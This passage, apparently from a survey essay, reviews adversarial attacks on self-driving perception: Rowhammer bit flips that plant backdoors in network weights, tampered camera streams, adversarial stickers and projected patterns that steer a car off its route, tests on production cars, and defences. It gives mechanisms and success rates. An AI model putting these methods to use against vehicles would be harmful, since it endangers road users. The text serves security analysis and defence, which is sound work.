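| Li and colleagues | Memory in two computers | Trigger works 99.6% of the time on average; accuracy falls by 0.06 percentage points | The weights, some clean pictures, and a program on the same machine |
| Roy and colleagues | Three DDR4 memory chips | Trigger works close to 90% of the time; accuracy stays above 83% | The weights, a program on the same machine, and a map of that chip's weak cells |
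| Wang and colleagues | An Intel processor with built-in graphics | Trigger works 88.9% of the time on average; accuracy averages 86.3% | All of the above, and the ability to pause the program running the network |
| Lin and colleagues | An NVIDIA A6000 graphics card | Accuracy falls by 56% to 80%, with no backdoor | A program on the same card, with error correction switched off |

Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, dispute how reliable the earlier attacks are. Only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, according to a figure they cite, and hammering usually flips other bits along with the one the attacker wants. An attack that needs only one flip in theory may therefore damage the network in practice. Their method maps the weak cells in a particular chip and builds the backdoor from all the flips that hammering will cause. The attack is more dependable as a result, but it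 works only on that device. Even chips of the same type from the same manufacturer have different weak cells, so an attacker targeting a fleet would have to repeat the process for every car.

In Wang, Roy and Fei's *BridgeHammer* (2026), the network runs on a graphics processor that shares memory with the main processor, so a program on the main processor can corrupt the weights without access to the graphics processor. *BridgeHammer* also assumes that this program can pause the one running the network. This is a strong assumption, because an operating system normally allows one program to pause another only if both belong to the same user.

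For cars, the most important condition is that the attacker can run a program on the perception computer. Cloud companies sell this access to strangers, but car makers don't, and signed software is meant to prevent it. None of these four studies attacked a car. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) found eight bit flips in GDDR6 memory, which Tesla's hardware 4 also uses, but all of them were on a single workstation card. In a car, Rowhammer would probably be a second step for an attacker who already had a program running on the computer. It is a more immediate concern where a shared server analyses images from many cameras.

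Several of the other conditions may be getting easier to meet. According to *GPUThor* (2026), error correction used to be a sufficient defence for graphics cards because attacks produced so few bit flips. The paper presents an attack on cards with error correction switched on. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't require the attacker to know the weights. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a counterpart to the one-bit method for quantized networks, which store weights as small integers to save memory.

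These changes happen after secure boot has finished, so run-time checks have to catch them. Li and colleagues object that such checks are periodic, so an attacker can flip the bit between two of them, and that frequent checks use processor time and memory bandwidth. But the bit has to stay flipped until the trigger appears in the network's input. If the car checked the network's weights every few seconds, the attacker would have to flip the bit just before the car reached the sign, which is much harder than flipping it at any time.

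### Pictures that change on the way to the model

The attacker can also alter the images between the camera and the model without changing either. *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) demonstrates this with a small Linux computer connected between a USB camera and the machine running the detector. The device adds the same pattern to every frame. The attacker uses the detector's weights to design the pattern, which can either remove detections or create many false ones.

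Like a sticker on the lens, this attack requires physical access to the victim's equipment once. But it avoids the optical limits that made the lens stickers so blurry, and the attacker can change the pattern without printing anything. As with the altered safeguards pictures, a signature made in the camera would expose the change, but secure boot would not.

In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) removed people and vehicles from the video of a camera at a road junction. Roadside equipment of this kind detects pedestrians and warns approaching cars about them. The attacker has broken into the roadside computer or the video stream. The attacker's software finds each object, finds the most recent frame in which that spot was empty, and blends the empty patch over the object.

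Altering the frames reduced detections by up to 97.59% on video from a test site in South Carolina. Each frame took 0.074 to 0.172 seconds on a graphics processor, or roughly 6 to 14 frames a second, which is close to real time but slower than many cameras record. Several ready-made tools for detecting edited images had difficulty telling the altered frames from real ones.

The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's detector, because the picture the detector receives contains no pedestrian, and even a perfectly robust network would correctly report none. Training the network to resist adversarial patterns therefore wouldn't help. Signed video would help if the attacker were tampering with the stream between the camera and the computer, but not if they controlled the computer that checks the signatures. Hasan and colleagues support their assumption of access mainly by pointing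 out that fixed roadside computers are widespread and exposed. Their experiment measures what an intruder could do, but not how hard it is to gain access.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* is more open about assuming that the attacker is already inside the vehicle, which it calls a "post-compromise threat model". It also gives the attacker the perception model's weights. The test vehicles were two small research platforms with default security settings, moving at 1 to 2 metres per second, so the results provide little evidence about how a production car would resist a break-in, which the study was not meant to test.

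The same experiments included an attacker who only projected false lane markings onto the floor. Both this attack and false steering commands sent from inside the vehicle made the vehicle steer badly while adding almost nothing to its computer's workload. A system that monitors only steering and workload might therefore be unable to distinguish an intrusion from projected lane markings.

### A software change that waits for a physical trigger

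Most of the attackers in this section can cause an error whenever they like, so they don't need a physical trigger. The exceptions are attackers who tamper with the system in advance and then need the right pattern to appear in front of the camera. They plant malware in a sensor and activate it with light, train a backdoor into a network before the manufacturer signs it, or flip bits in loaded weights. The altered lens is similar, but the advance change is to the optics.

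The usual division between physical and software attackers leaves out these combinations because it assumes each attacker makes only one kind of change. The system's output is f(C(s), w), where s is the scene and w is the weights. Research on stickers varies only s, and an integrity check examines only w, so neither covers an attacker who chooses both.

Li and colleagues measured this effect on a set of German road signs. Their trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer 4.6% of the time with the approved weights and 99.4% of the time with the flipped bit. The flipped bit without the trigger produced it 3.3% of the time. Testing the approved network against the trigger, or the altered network on ordinary signs, would therefore miss the attack. The triggers were digital, so a printed version would still have to work when captured by a camera.

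Different people can make the two changes, even in different years. In the lidar study's threat model, the person with the light source needs only the code and rough details such as the sensor's wavelength. That person can't access the vehicle's software or see its data, which is how papers on physical attacks usually describe their attacker.

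## Why not simply knock the sign down?

Someone who can reach a stop sign to put stickers on it can also put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) builds a general objection on this point. A crafted pattern takes expertise, has to work in different light and from different angles, and may fail on a network it wasn't designed for. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every detector, because no upright sign is left to detect.

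Gilmer and colleagues criticised a rule, which they found in well over fifty papers on defences, that gives the attacker a randomly chosen picture and allows only changes within a small limit ε. Nobody enforces that limit at a road junction, so a researcher who assumes it has to explain why a real attacker would accept it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attackers would need an undetectable change, and didn't find a compelling example.

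### Five kinds of permitted change

They suggest classifying attackers by what they may show the system.

| Class | What the attacker may present | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person could detect | None they found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
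| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise worn past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Attackers often don't need to keep their changes small. The boxing pirates have no reason to hide theirs, because their viewers will put up with a cropped picture or a thick border. Stickers on a stop sign can be just as visible if the attacker only needs human drivers to still see a stop sign. If the attacker doesn't care what drivers see, the attack is unconstrained, and putting a bag over the sign is enough.

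A defence built for small changes may give no protection against the other classes. Gilmer and colleagues tested a leading defence for a classifier of handwritten digits, which had survived many attacks within its permitted ε. They changed only background pixels, by any amount, which left the digit readable. The classifier misclassified every altered image. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well. This required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six attempts per image.

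### Cars have to cope with missing signs

Gilmer and colleagues also point out that signs blow over in the wind, that some junctions lack the signs they should have, and that no detector finds every sign. A car has to handle all of this safely even if nobody attacks it. If it can cross the junction safely without detecting the sign, it is protected whether an attacker hides the sign with a sticker or removes it.

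This argument covers only hiding attacks, not attacks that make a car misread a stop sign as a speed limit. A car's response to a missing signal can also cause problems. During a major power cut in San Francisco in 2025, driverless cars stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of intersections, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Unlike a dead traffic light, a missing sign may leave nothing for the car to detect.

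If ordinary failures matter this much, a defence that makes the detector worse on ordinary signs may do more harm than good. Suppose that a share q of inputs comes from an attacker. Let e be the error rate on ordinary inputs and r the error rate under attack, with subscript 0 for the undefended network and 1 for the defended one. The defence reduces total errors only if

q(r₀ − r₁) > (1 − q)(e₁ − e₀)

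For one published defence, Gilmer and colleagues report that q would have to be at least 7.1%. That seems very high for stop signs.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with part of this reasoning. He argues that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and reuse them on other models. A detector that misses one sign in a thousand at random is a different problem from one that misses a chosen sign every time. But putting a bag over the sign also makes every detector miss it every time, so his point supports studying attackers more than it supports limiting them to small changes.

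### Reasons to leave the sign standing

The patterns that work on real signs are usually visible, which weakens the argument that an attacker would choose one because people won't notice it. *ShapeShifter* (2018), which attacks the Faster R-CNN detector, found that alterations robust enough for the physical world were also more conspicuous and could make the sign hard for people to recognise. It therefore altered only the red area and left the white lettering intact, so that a driver would still see a stop sign, though an odd one. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) questions whether the attack needs to be subtle at all, since in most cases nobody is checking what the machine sees.

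A less noticeable attack may also last longer, which Gilmer and colleagues and Serban and colleagues both accept as an advantage, though not as something every attacker needs. Suppose that a bag stays on the sign for a time B before someone removes it, and that a sticker stays for a time S and fools a share p of passing cars. The sticker affects more of these cars only if

p·S > B

If it fools half of them, it has to stay up more than twice as long as the bag. None of these papers measures B or S. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that passengers would become suspicious if cars kept failing to stop, so success might also shorten S. An attacker who wants a single crash gains little from the extra time.

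Gilmer and colleagues mention deniability as another possible benefit. Stickers can pass for graffiti, but a knocked-down sign can look as if the wind blew it over, so stickers seem to offer little advantage here.

A better reason is that attackers can choose their victims more narrowly. Removing a sign endangers every driver at the junction, while a sticker affects only cars with a detector it can fool. The projector and laser attacks described earlier can target a single car. An attacker could also cover the sign with a bag just before the target arrived and remove it afterwards, but nearby drivers would see this and might miss the sign themselves.

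The attacker may also want something that removing a sign can't achieve, such as sending a car to a destination of the attacker's choice. This is much harder to do by simple means than changing a stop sign into a speed limit or making a sign appear where there isn't one. For the first, the attacker could cover the stop sign with a picture of a speed-limit sign. For the second, the attacker could use a shirt with a road sign printed on it, which shops sell.

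### Sending a car to another destination

In *Beyond Crash*, the attacker drives in front of the victim's car with a screen on the back of their vehicle. The screen shows patterns that make the victim's driving network steer left, steer right or continue straight. The attacker aims to lead the car off its route while it drives normally, so a passenger who doesn't know the city may not notice.

The attacker prepares patterns for five steering angles in advance, using the network's weights or a similar network, along with a map and street-level images. On the road, a rear-facing camera shows how the victim is responding. Let d be the victim's sideways distance from the attacker's chosen route and θ the angle between its heading and that route. The attacker's software calculates the correction

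Δφ = −k₁d − k₂θ

where k₁ and k₂ are fixed constants, and displays the pattern with the closest steering angle. At red lights and stop signs, it switches the screen off. The attacker can't see the victim's planned route or the network's outputs. But the attack does assume that the victim drives mainly by camera, and the attacker has to stay about 12 metres ahead for the whole journey.

The researchers tested the attack in the CARLA simulator on two driving networks, SimLingo and TCP. For each of 13 ordinary routes, they created three false routes, with one, two and three intersections. Each network reached the attacker's destination on 34 of the 39 false routes, including 10 of the 13 with three intersections. The researchers also tested one route in 14 combinations of weather and light, and the victim followed it to the end in 11. Heavy rain and reflections from a low sun caused the failures.

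These simulations don't include a run with the same vehicle ahead and a blank screen, so some of the effect could come from the victim car following the one in front. Its steering did, however, move in the intended direction after about three-quarters of the pattern changes. The victim car also failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs, whereas it stopped properly at all of them when it drove the same routes on its own. It had stopped once behind the attacker's car but didn't stop again at the line. A passenger might take this for an ordinary rolling stop, but the study had no passengers to test that.

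In tests on four routes, patterns designed on one version of TCP also worked well on two others, but all three used the same type of image-processing network. A filter meant to smooth out adversarial patches reduced successful hijacks from 13 of 14 routes to 9. In four of the five failed hijacks, the car covered 98% to 99% of the false route.

The physical test was much more limited. A small model car drove indoors behind another that carried a phone as its screen. In one of the two rooms, the left-turn pattern produced an average steering angle of about 20 degrees to the left, compared with about 1 degree to the right without a pattern. But the researchers had programmed the car always to go straight, so the test could not show a car being diverted from its destination.

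The study therefore shows that patterns can steer a real camera-driven model car and lead a simulated car to the wrong place. It is still the best answer to Gilmer and colleagues, because the obvious crude methods don't achieve the same thing. Fake roadworks could force a car onto another route, but they would also divert other traffic and couldn't adjust to the car's movements. If the attacker only wants to trap the passenger, though, blocking the road is far easier.

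### Is there an easier attack?

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use the objection as a test in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They call a use of adversarial examples contrived if the threat model allows another attack that is easier or more effective.

Read strictly, this standard is very demanding, because an attack would have to be both the easiest and the most effective available. Elsewhere, they ask only that it work at least about as well as low-tech methods. A sensible version would reject an attack only if another permitted attack is at least as easy and at least as effective, and is better in one of these respects. Under any of these versions, a researcher can make almost any attack pass by writing a threat model that forbids the alternatives, so each prohibition needs a reason.

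Whether an attacker has reason to put stickers on a stop sign depends on the goal. If any crash will do, knocking the sign down is cheaper and more reliable. An attacker who needs human drivers to still see a stop sign can't remove or cover it, but can use stickers. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge this exception, noting that a covered sign would also fool some people. The exception is reasonable for an attacker who wants only automated cars to fail, perhaps to discredit their manufacturer.

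Gilmer and colleagues consider an attacker who has to impersonate an authorised person at a face-recognition gate. The best method depends on whether there is a guard and what the guard checks. If a guard compares the visitor with the stored photograph, patterned spectacles that fool only the software won't be enough, and the attacker would do better with a high-quality mask that fools both. If there is no guard, the attacker can hold up or wear anything that fools the software. Spectacles make most sense if a guard watches for suspicious behaviour but doesn't compare faces. Even then, the attacker only has to look like a real person with an uncovered face, and doesn't have to stay close to their own appearance.

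Alternatives to a patch for hiding a vehicle from aerial detection include camouflage, decoys and parking under a tree. Hartnett and colleagues filmed a Jeep in the California desert from a drone, mostly at 400 feet, with printed patches on its roof or on the ground, and ran the video through four versions of Faster R-CNN. The patches had been very effective on image files, where one detector's accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.45 to 0.27 with a random pattern and to 0.00 with a designed patch of the same size. In the desert, the researchers found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended, but dust and trees did interfere with detection of the Jeep.

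The printed patches could still cause false detections in close-up phone pictures, so printing alone hadn't ruined them. Size is a more likely explanation. One patch would have been about 48 metres wide at the scale of the satellite pictures used to design it, but the print was only 1.2 metres wide. In a digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect.

The attack could have been stronger. For all but one patch, Hartnett and colleagues left out the averaging over viewing conditions that Eykholt and colleagues used to make their stickers work. The patches also tended to produce false detections on themselves, which makes them better suited to decoys than to hiding the vehicle underneath. A better patch might do well, but it would still have to compete with camouflage netting, which requires no knowledge of the detector. The study didn't test camouflage or ordinary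 decoys.

### Cones and number plates

Gilmer and colleagues argue that drivers who want to avoid traffic cameras have little use for an adversarial number plate. People can review the photographs, so a plate that fools only the software might lead to a human check. A retractable cover or fake mud would hide the number from both the software and the reviewers. Gilmer and colleagues also mention sprays sold to overexpose the plate in photographs, but give no evidence that these work.

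There is better evidence that people have stopped robotaxis with traffic cones. In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged people to put cones on the hoods of empty driverless cars. The protest became known as the "Week of Cone", according to Fortune (2023). A Mission Local reporter who went out with the group described it stopping one Waymo and one Cruise robotaxi within 45 minutes. KQED described a driverless car flashing its lights and staying put after activists placed a cone on it.

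It is less clear why the cars stopped. Waymo said the activists had misunderstood how its cars work, and neither company would confirm or deny the effect, according to SFist's *Pranksters Claim They Can Stop Self-Driving Cars With Orange Cones* (2023). The perception system may have made no error, since there really was a cone in front of the windscreen. If so, training the network to resist adversarial patterns wouldn't help.

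In Denver in 2026, a man repeatedly stopped his car in front of Waymo vehicles, placed cones around them and threw eggs. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that a Waymo investigator told police of about 30 such incidents. The man could choose which vehicles to target without a projector, a laser or any knowledge of the network. The legal risk was low at first. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, quotes the district attorney's spokesman as saying that no crime seemed to have occurred because there was no damage. Officials were still collecting evidence and looking for a legal way to stop him.

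## Do these attacks work on commercial systems?

Traffic cones have stopped robotaxis on public streets, but researchers have tested few of their crafted patterns on commercial driving systems. They usually test on networks they have downloaded or trained themselves. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, reports physical tests of altered road signs, printed on A4 paper, against four academic classifiers, including the GTSRB-CNN that Eykholt and colleagues built in 2017. Ju and colleagues name Tesla as an example of the vision-based systems their camouflage targets, but they tested it on openly available detectors.

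Even a road test may not involve the car's own system. For *Rogue Signs* (2018), researchers drove towards printed signs at about 10 miles an hour, using a GoPro behind the windscreen and software they had assembled themselves. Their classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 95.74% of the frames in which it detected an altered sign.

### Early tests on single products

*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* describes an early test on an off-the-shelf driver-assistance camera. The attack used projected light, which a drone could deliver. The researchers contrasted their test with studies that had trained a classifier and then found weaknesses in it.

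In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at the car electronics supplier Harman attacked the sign recognition built into a production car. They could see only the speed limit it reported, not its weights, architecture or scores. They therefore trained their own classifiers on German speed-limit signs, designed altered signs to fool those classifiers, and tried the signs on the car. They initially expected fewer than 5% of the signs to fool the car as well. They limited the alterations to shades of grey so that they would look like wear or sun damage.

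Morgulis and colleagues report that their signs consistently fooled the car in drive-by tests, and they call this the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The result shows that attacks can transfer to a real product, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they do, because the researchers could keep adjusting their method until some signs succeeded.

The best-known test is *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by the security company McAfee, which used two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both had a camera from Mobileye, whose systems were in over 40 million vehicles at the time. Four stickers that the researchers had designed on their own classifier made the car read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers then removed stickers one at a time to see when the attack would fail, and found that a single piece of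 black tape about two inches long, extending the middle bar of the 3, still caused the misreading.

They also tested how the car responded to the misread sign. When the driver switched on cruise control with a double tap of the lever, the car set its target speed to the false limit and began to accelerate. The driver braked well before it reached 85. This is one of the few experiments in which an altered sign changed how a production car moved and not only what it displayed.

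The tape is a poor example of an adversarial pattern, though, because it makes a 3 look something like an 8, and someone could have thought of it without a surrogate model. Mobileye replied that a person could have misread the sign too, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*. Fortune (2020) reports that McAfee did not regard the problem as a serious risk to motorists. McAfee's researchers also tested a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera. It did not appear susceptible, but they call that testing very limited.

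### Two successes in thirty

An attack's success on one car doesn't show that it works on cars in general. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four production car models. Their project website adds a fifth model as a decoy so that readers can't be certain which manufacturers' cars they tested. They estimate that the models they tested account for at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023.

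They chose an attacker who knows nothing about the car's network and designs the pattern on a surrogate network. This is the natural starting point for a commercial system, because the manufacturer doesn't publish the network and a driver sees only the final result, as Morgulis and colleagues had found. It also suited their question of whether existing attacks, used as their inventors describe them, have a general effect on cars people drive today.

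The first attack was the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues. The second, SIB, can hide a sign or make a false one appear. Jia and Lu (2022) designed the third, described in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, for a system based on the YOLOv5 detector and a moving camera. Wang and colleagues used YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, and stop signs and 25 mph signs as targets. They tested outdoors on sunny afternoons, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, so poor light can't explain the failures.

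Two of the 30 combinations of attack and car function succeeded, a rate of 6.67%. The average in the original papers, which had mostly tested academic models, was 51.6%. One attack succeeded every time against one function of one car, so a driver of that model would have been exposed to a publicly available method. Jia and Lu's attack had previously worked on a single vehicle, but Wang and colleagues could not repeat that success across the four they tested.

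Earlier experiments with surrogates showed that attacks transfer unreliably to an unfamiliar network. Wang and colleagues also found that the cars' software had a feature that academic tests had left out.

### Signs that the car remembers

Most academic tests run the detector on each frame and count the frames in which it errs. Three of the four cars, however, kept a detected sign in memory until they no longer needed to react to it, typically when they had passed it. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation because it depends on the car's position and not on a timer. It is useful in ordinary driving, where a lorry may block the camera's view of a sign that still applies.

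The system's memory of detected signs makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. To hide a sign, the attacker has to prevent every detection during the approach, because a single detection puts the sign into memory. An appearing attack needs only one false detection, which the system then keeps in memory.

A simplified calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that the network gets n separate looks at the sign, and that the attack succeeds at each look with probability p, independently of the others. A hiding attack then succeeds against the whole system with probability

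pⁿ

An appearing attack fails only if it fails at all n looks, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. It therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 looks, the results are as follows.

| Success at each look | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 0% | 18% |
| 10% | Almost 0% | 88% |
| 50% | About 0.0001% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 12% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 82% | Almost 100% |

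An attack that hides the sign at 90% of looks would make the car miss it on only about one approach in eight. A false sign that the network detects at just 10% of looks would register with the car on most approaches. To succeed on half of approaches, a hiding attack must work at about 97% of looks, while an appearing attack must work at only about 3%.

Consecutive looks are not independent. If the light and viewing angle hardly change, a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If the attack works either at every look or at none, hiding and appearing both succeed with probability p, and the memory makes no difference. Without assuming independence, we can say only that hiding succeeds at most as often as it does at its worst look, and appearing at least as often as it does at its best. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that, with this kind of memory,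 hiding is at least as hard as appearing.

The number of detections a car requires also matters. If it stores a sign only after two detections, the hiding attack with p = 0.9 succeeds 39% of the time instead of 12%, and the appearing attack with p = 0.1 drops from 88% to 61%. (Requiring agreement over time can also be a deliberate defence.)

Wang and colleagues' metrics are built around the spatial memory, so they depend on the car's position during the approach, whereas the calculation above treats all 20 looks as equal. A car that first detects a stop sign from five metres away stores it in memory but may be too close to stop. Only looks from which the car can still react should count towards n.

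On the paper's metrics, existing hiding and appearing attacks differed by at least 93.8 percentage points in some comparisons. Success rates measured on the network alone could differ by about 50 points from those measured against the whole system.

These corrections apply to white-box attackers too. Knowing the weights helps an attacker raise p, the per-frame success rate, but the memory comes after the network, and a hiding attack still has to succeed throughout the approach. If it had to succeed on 20 independent looks, Eykholt and colleagues' outdoor poster (72.5% of frames) would succeed on 0.16% of approaches, and Liu and colleagues' laser attack (93.2%) on 24%. Real looks aren't independent, so these figures don't predict results on a real car, but they show that an attack can succeed on most frames and still fail on most approaches.

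Reporting the best stretch of video is a worse problem because it leaves out what the car detected earlier. Zhu and colleagues' sound-triggered patch hid an object in all of the best 150 consecutive frames, but if the car had detected a stop sign in the frame before them, it would have remembered the sign throughout. An attacker who triggers the patch remotely therefore has to start before the car first detects the sign, when the car may still be out of the equipment's range. An appearing attack, which makes the car detect an object that isn't there, may need to succeed only briefly.

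McAfee's tape falls between these cases because it replaces one speed limit with another. An attacker relying on it would want the car to read 85 at least once and never to read 35. If the car reads both numbers from the same sign, the outcome depends on how its software resolves the conflict.

### Generated signs on two production cars

If memory makes appearing attacks more likely to succeed, they are the obvious ones to try on commercial systems. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried them in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, using images that a text-to-image model generated from written descriptions. Two of the researchers had also worked on the four-car study.

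Their attack, DiffSign, describes a road sign to the image model but replaces the feature that people rely on most, usually the lettering, with something else, such as a ghost or a panda. It then adjusts the picture until a surrogate detector recognises it as the intended sign. The quantity it minimises is

L = Lₛ + λL_d

L_d is small when the detector's confidence in the false sign exceeds a set threshold. L_s is small when, according to CLIP, the picture matches the altered description. The weight λ balances the two. Without L_d, the attack almost never worked. Without L_s, it worked just as well on detectors, but the pictures often contained the word "STOP", which the attack was meant to avoid.

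Ma and colleagues used YOLOv5 as their surrogate, partly because attacks designed on it had already transferred to commercial vehicles. They printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square, imitating a 5 km/h limit sign and, for one car, a sign warning of children crossing. They drove two production cars from leading brands past the posters on a sunny afternoon. Each car made ten runs per scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or to the side, while a researcher in the back seat watched the displays.

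The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away and made sure it had cleared its memory, so that a success in one run could not carry over to the next.

The two studies differ in several ways that might explain the apparent reversal of the earlier result. Ma and colleagues tested only appearing attacks, which memory helps, and imitated different signs. Their pictures also depend less on the surrogate. In a digital simulation, SIB fooled the detector it was designed on 98.6% of the time but none of the seven others more than 20.4% of the time, while DiffSign averaged 82.7% across all eight. Nobody has separated these explanations, and Ma and colleagues say they don't understand why the pictures transfer so well.

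The attacks may work partly because the pictures still look like signs. In a separate comparison, removing the lettering from a stop sign reduced the share of people who recognised it to 19%, while the detector still recognised it 82% of the time. The detector seems to rely less on the word than people do, and more on the red octagon. An attacker who keeps the shape and colour therefore exploits cues that many detectors probably use. Knowing how often the two cars reacted to a plain sign shape with no optimised pattern would have shown how much the optimisation contributed.

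People can also notice the attack. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign of the type it imitated, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life. DiffSign still did better than most of the earlier attacks in the survey.

Memory also affects how to interpret the frame-by-frame results. With a camera set up like those in Baidu's Apollo driving system, the false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues argue that memory would raise even the night result to 100% success against a commercial system. That follows from the reasoning above, but they tested production cars only in daylight and did not test a stop sign on them.

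Ma and colleagues measured the effect on driving only in the CARLA simulator. The simulated car stopped for the DiffSign picture in all ten runs and for none of the three rival pictures. SIB produced detections in the simulator, but only at short range, too late to influence the car. An appearing attack therefore needs at least one detection early enough to affect driving. On the production cars, the only evidence is what the dashboard displayed, and they caution that two systems and two types of sign may not represent other vehicles.

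### Emergency lights with no attacker

Some failures of commercial driving systems occur without a crafted pattern. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) starts from 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Investigators had identified driver distraction as a primary cause, but neither the manufacturer nor the regulator had published a technical explanation.

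The researchers mounted emergency lights on ordinary cars and filmed them with the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance products, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3. They ran the video through four openly available detectors. In two frames from the Tesla's camera, one detector's confidence score for the car was 98% with the lights off and 3% with them on. In a recording of a light that flashed about 1.3 times a second, the confidence scores rose and fell at the same frequency.

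The effect varied with the equipment and surroundings. Faster R-CNN's confidence fell below 0.4 in about 20% of frames with red and blue lights, but stayed above 0.9 in about 90% of frames with blue lights alone. The effect was stronger in the dark, while the detectors' confidence stayed high in bright daylight.

Feldman and colleagues also tested three common trackers and found that none filled the gaps. Wang and colleagues' cars, by contrast, kept signs in memory, perhaps because signs stay in place, while vehicles can move. Software that kept every vehicle in memory until the camera had passed its position would soon report many cars that had already driven off.

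*PaniCar* tested the cameras of seven commercial systems but none of their detectors. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the actual causes of the Tesla crashes may differ from what they found. The US road safety regulator told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. This is evidence that a problem exists, but it doesn't confirm their explanation.

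An attacker could put emergency lights by the road without knowing anything about the car's network. Tesla thanked the researchers for their report but said that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. This exclusion only concerns rewards, so it doesn't show that Tesla ignores the problem. A car has to detect a fire engine with its lights on whether or not the threat model includes an attacker, because fire engines are part of normal traffic.

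### What a failed transfer shows

The 28 failures in the four-car study are good evidence about one kind of attacker, who uses a published method to design a pattern on a common detector and then tries it on a car. All 28 come from three methods and two surrogate models, so they are not independent, and a shared weakness in the patterns could account for many of them.

These tests reveal little about an attacker who has the network's weights. SIB's results show that the same pattern can be nearly perfect on one detector and nearly useless on another. Someone who tested it only on YOLOv5, where it succeeded 0.5% of the time, might have called SIB harmless, but a designer who knew YOLOv5's weights would have produced a different pattern. Kühnapfel and colleagues' work on Tesla's computer suggests that a determined attacker can obtain a production network, although none of the tests described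 here used one.

Memory also makes it harder to tell why a hiding attack failed. If the network missed the sign in 90% of looks, the car would still display it on most approaches, so the researcher would record a failed attack and the network would seem robust despite a serious weakness. A failed appearing attack is more informative, because memory helps this kind of attack succeed. Under the assumptions of the calculation above, an appearing attack that fails more often than not over 20 looks must have a success rate below about 3.4% per look.

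Memory should still help against hiding attacks after attackers overcome the failure of their patterns to transfer between models. An attacker who gets the weights can immediately design a better pattern, but still has to keep the sign hidden for the whole time the car could usefully detect it. The same memory would also preserve any false sign that a better pattern created.

A test result can also become outdated when the car's software or camera changes. McAfee's tape worked on the 2016 Teslas but apparently not on the newer Mobileye camera. An update could also make a car vulnerable to an old pattern, if the manufacturer replaces a network that happened to resist it with one that doesn't. Existing patterns may also survive an update. *Beyond Crash* moved patterns from one version of a driving network to two others to represent firmware updates, and the patterns kept working.

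## Which defences are adequate against which attacker?

An attack that fails on a car today may work after the car's next update, so a record of failed attacks is a weak reason to trust the car. A defence that works against a stated kind of attacker would be a better reason. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) sorts defences by whether they alter the picture before the neural network receives it, change the network itself, or check its output. How well any of them works depends heavily on what the researchers assumed about the attacker.

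### Keeping the model secret

A manufacturer that keeps its network's weights secret forces the attacker to design patterns on a surrogate model. This defence works only while the attacker can't extract the weights or query the car often enough to train a close copy.

Keeping the model secret seems to have helped in the four-car study, where few of the attacks designed on surrogate models worked. It did little against Ma and colleagues' generated signs, perhaps because the signs kept shapes and colours that many detectors rely on.

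If secrecy fails, it can fail for every car with the same network at once, and the manufacturer may never find out.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the network learns from pictures that the developer has altered to mislead it. The usual version looks for weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For each training picture, the developer searches for the small change that causes the largest error, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce that error. The attacker may know everything about the finished network but may change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount.

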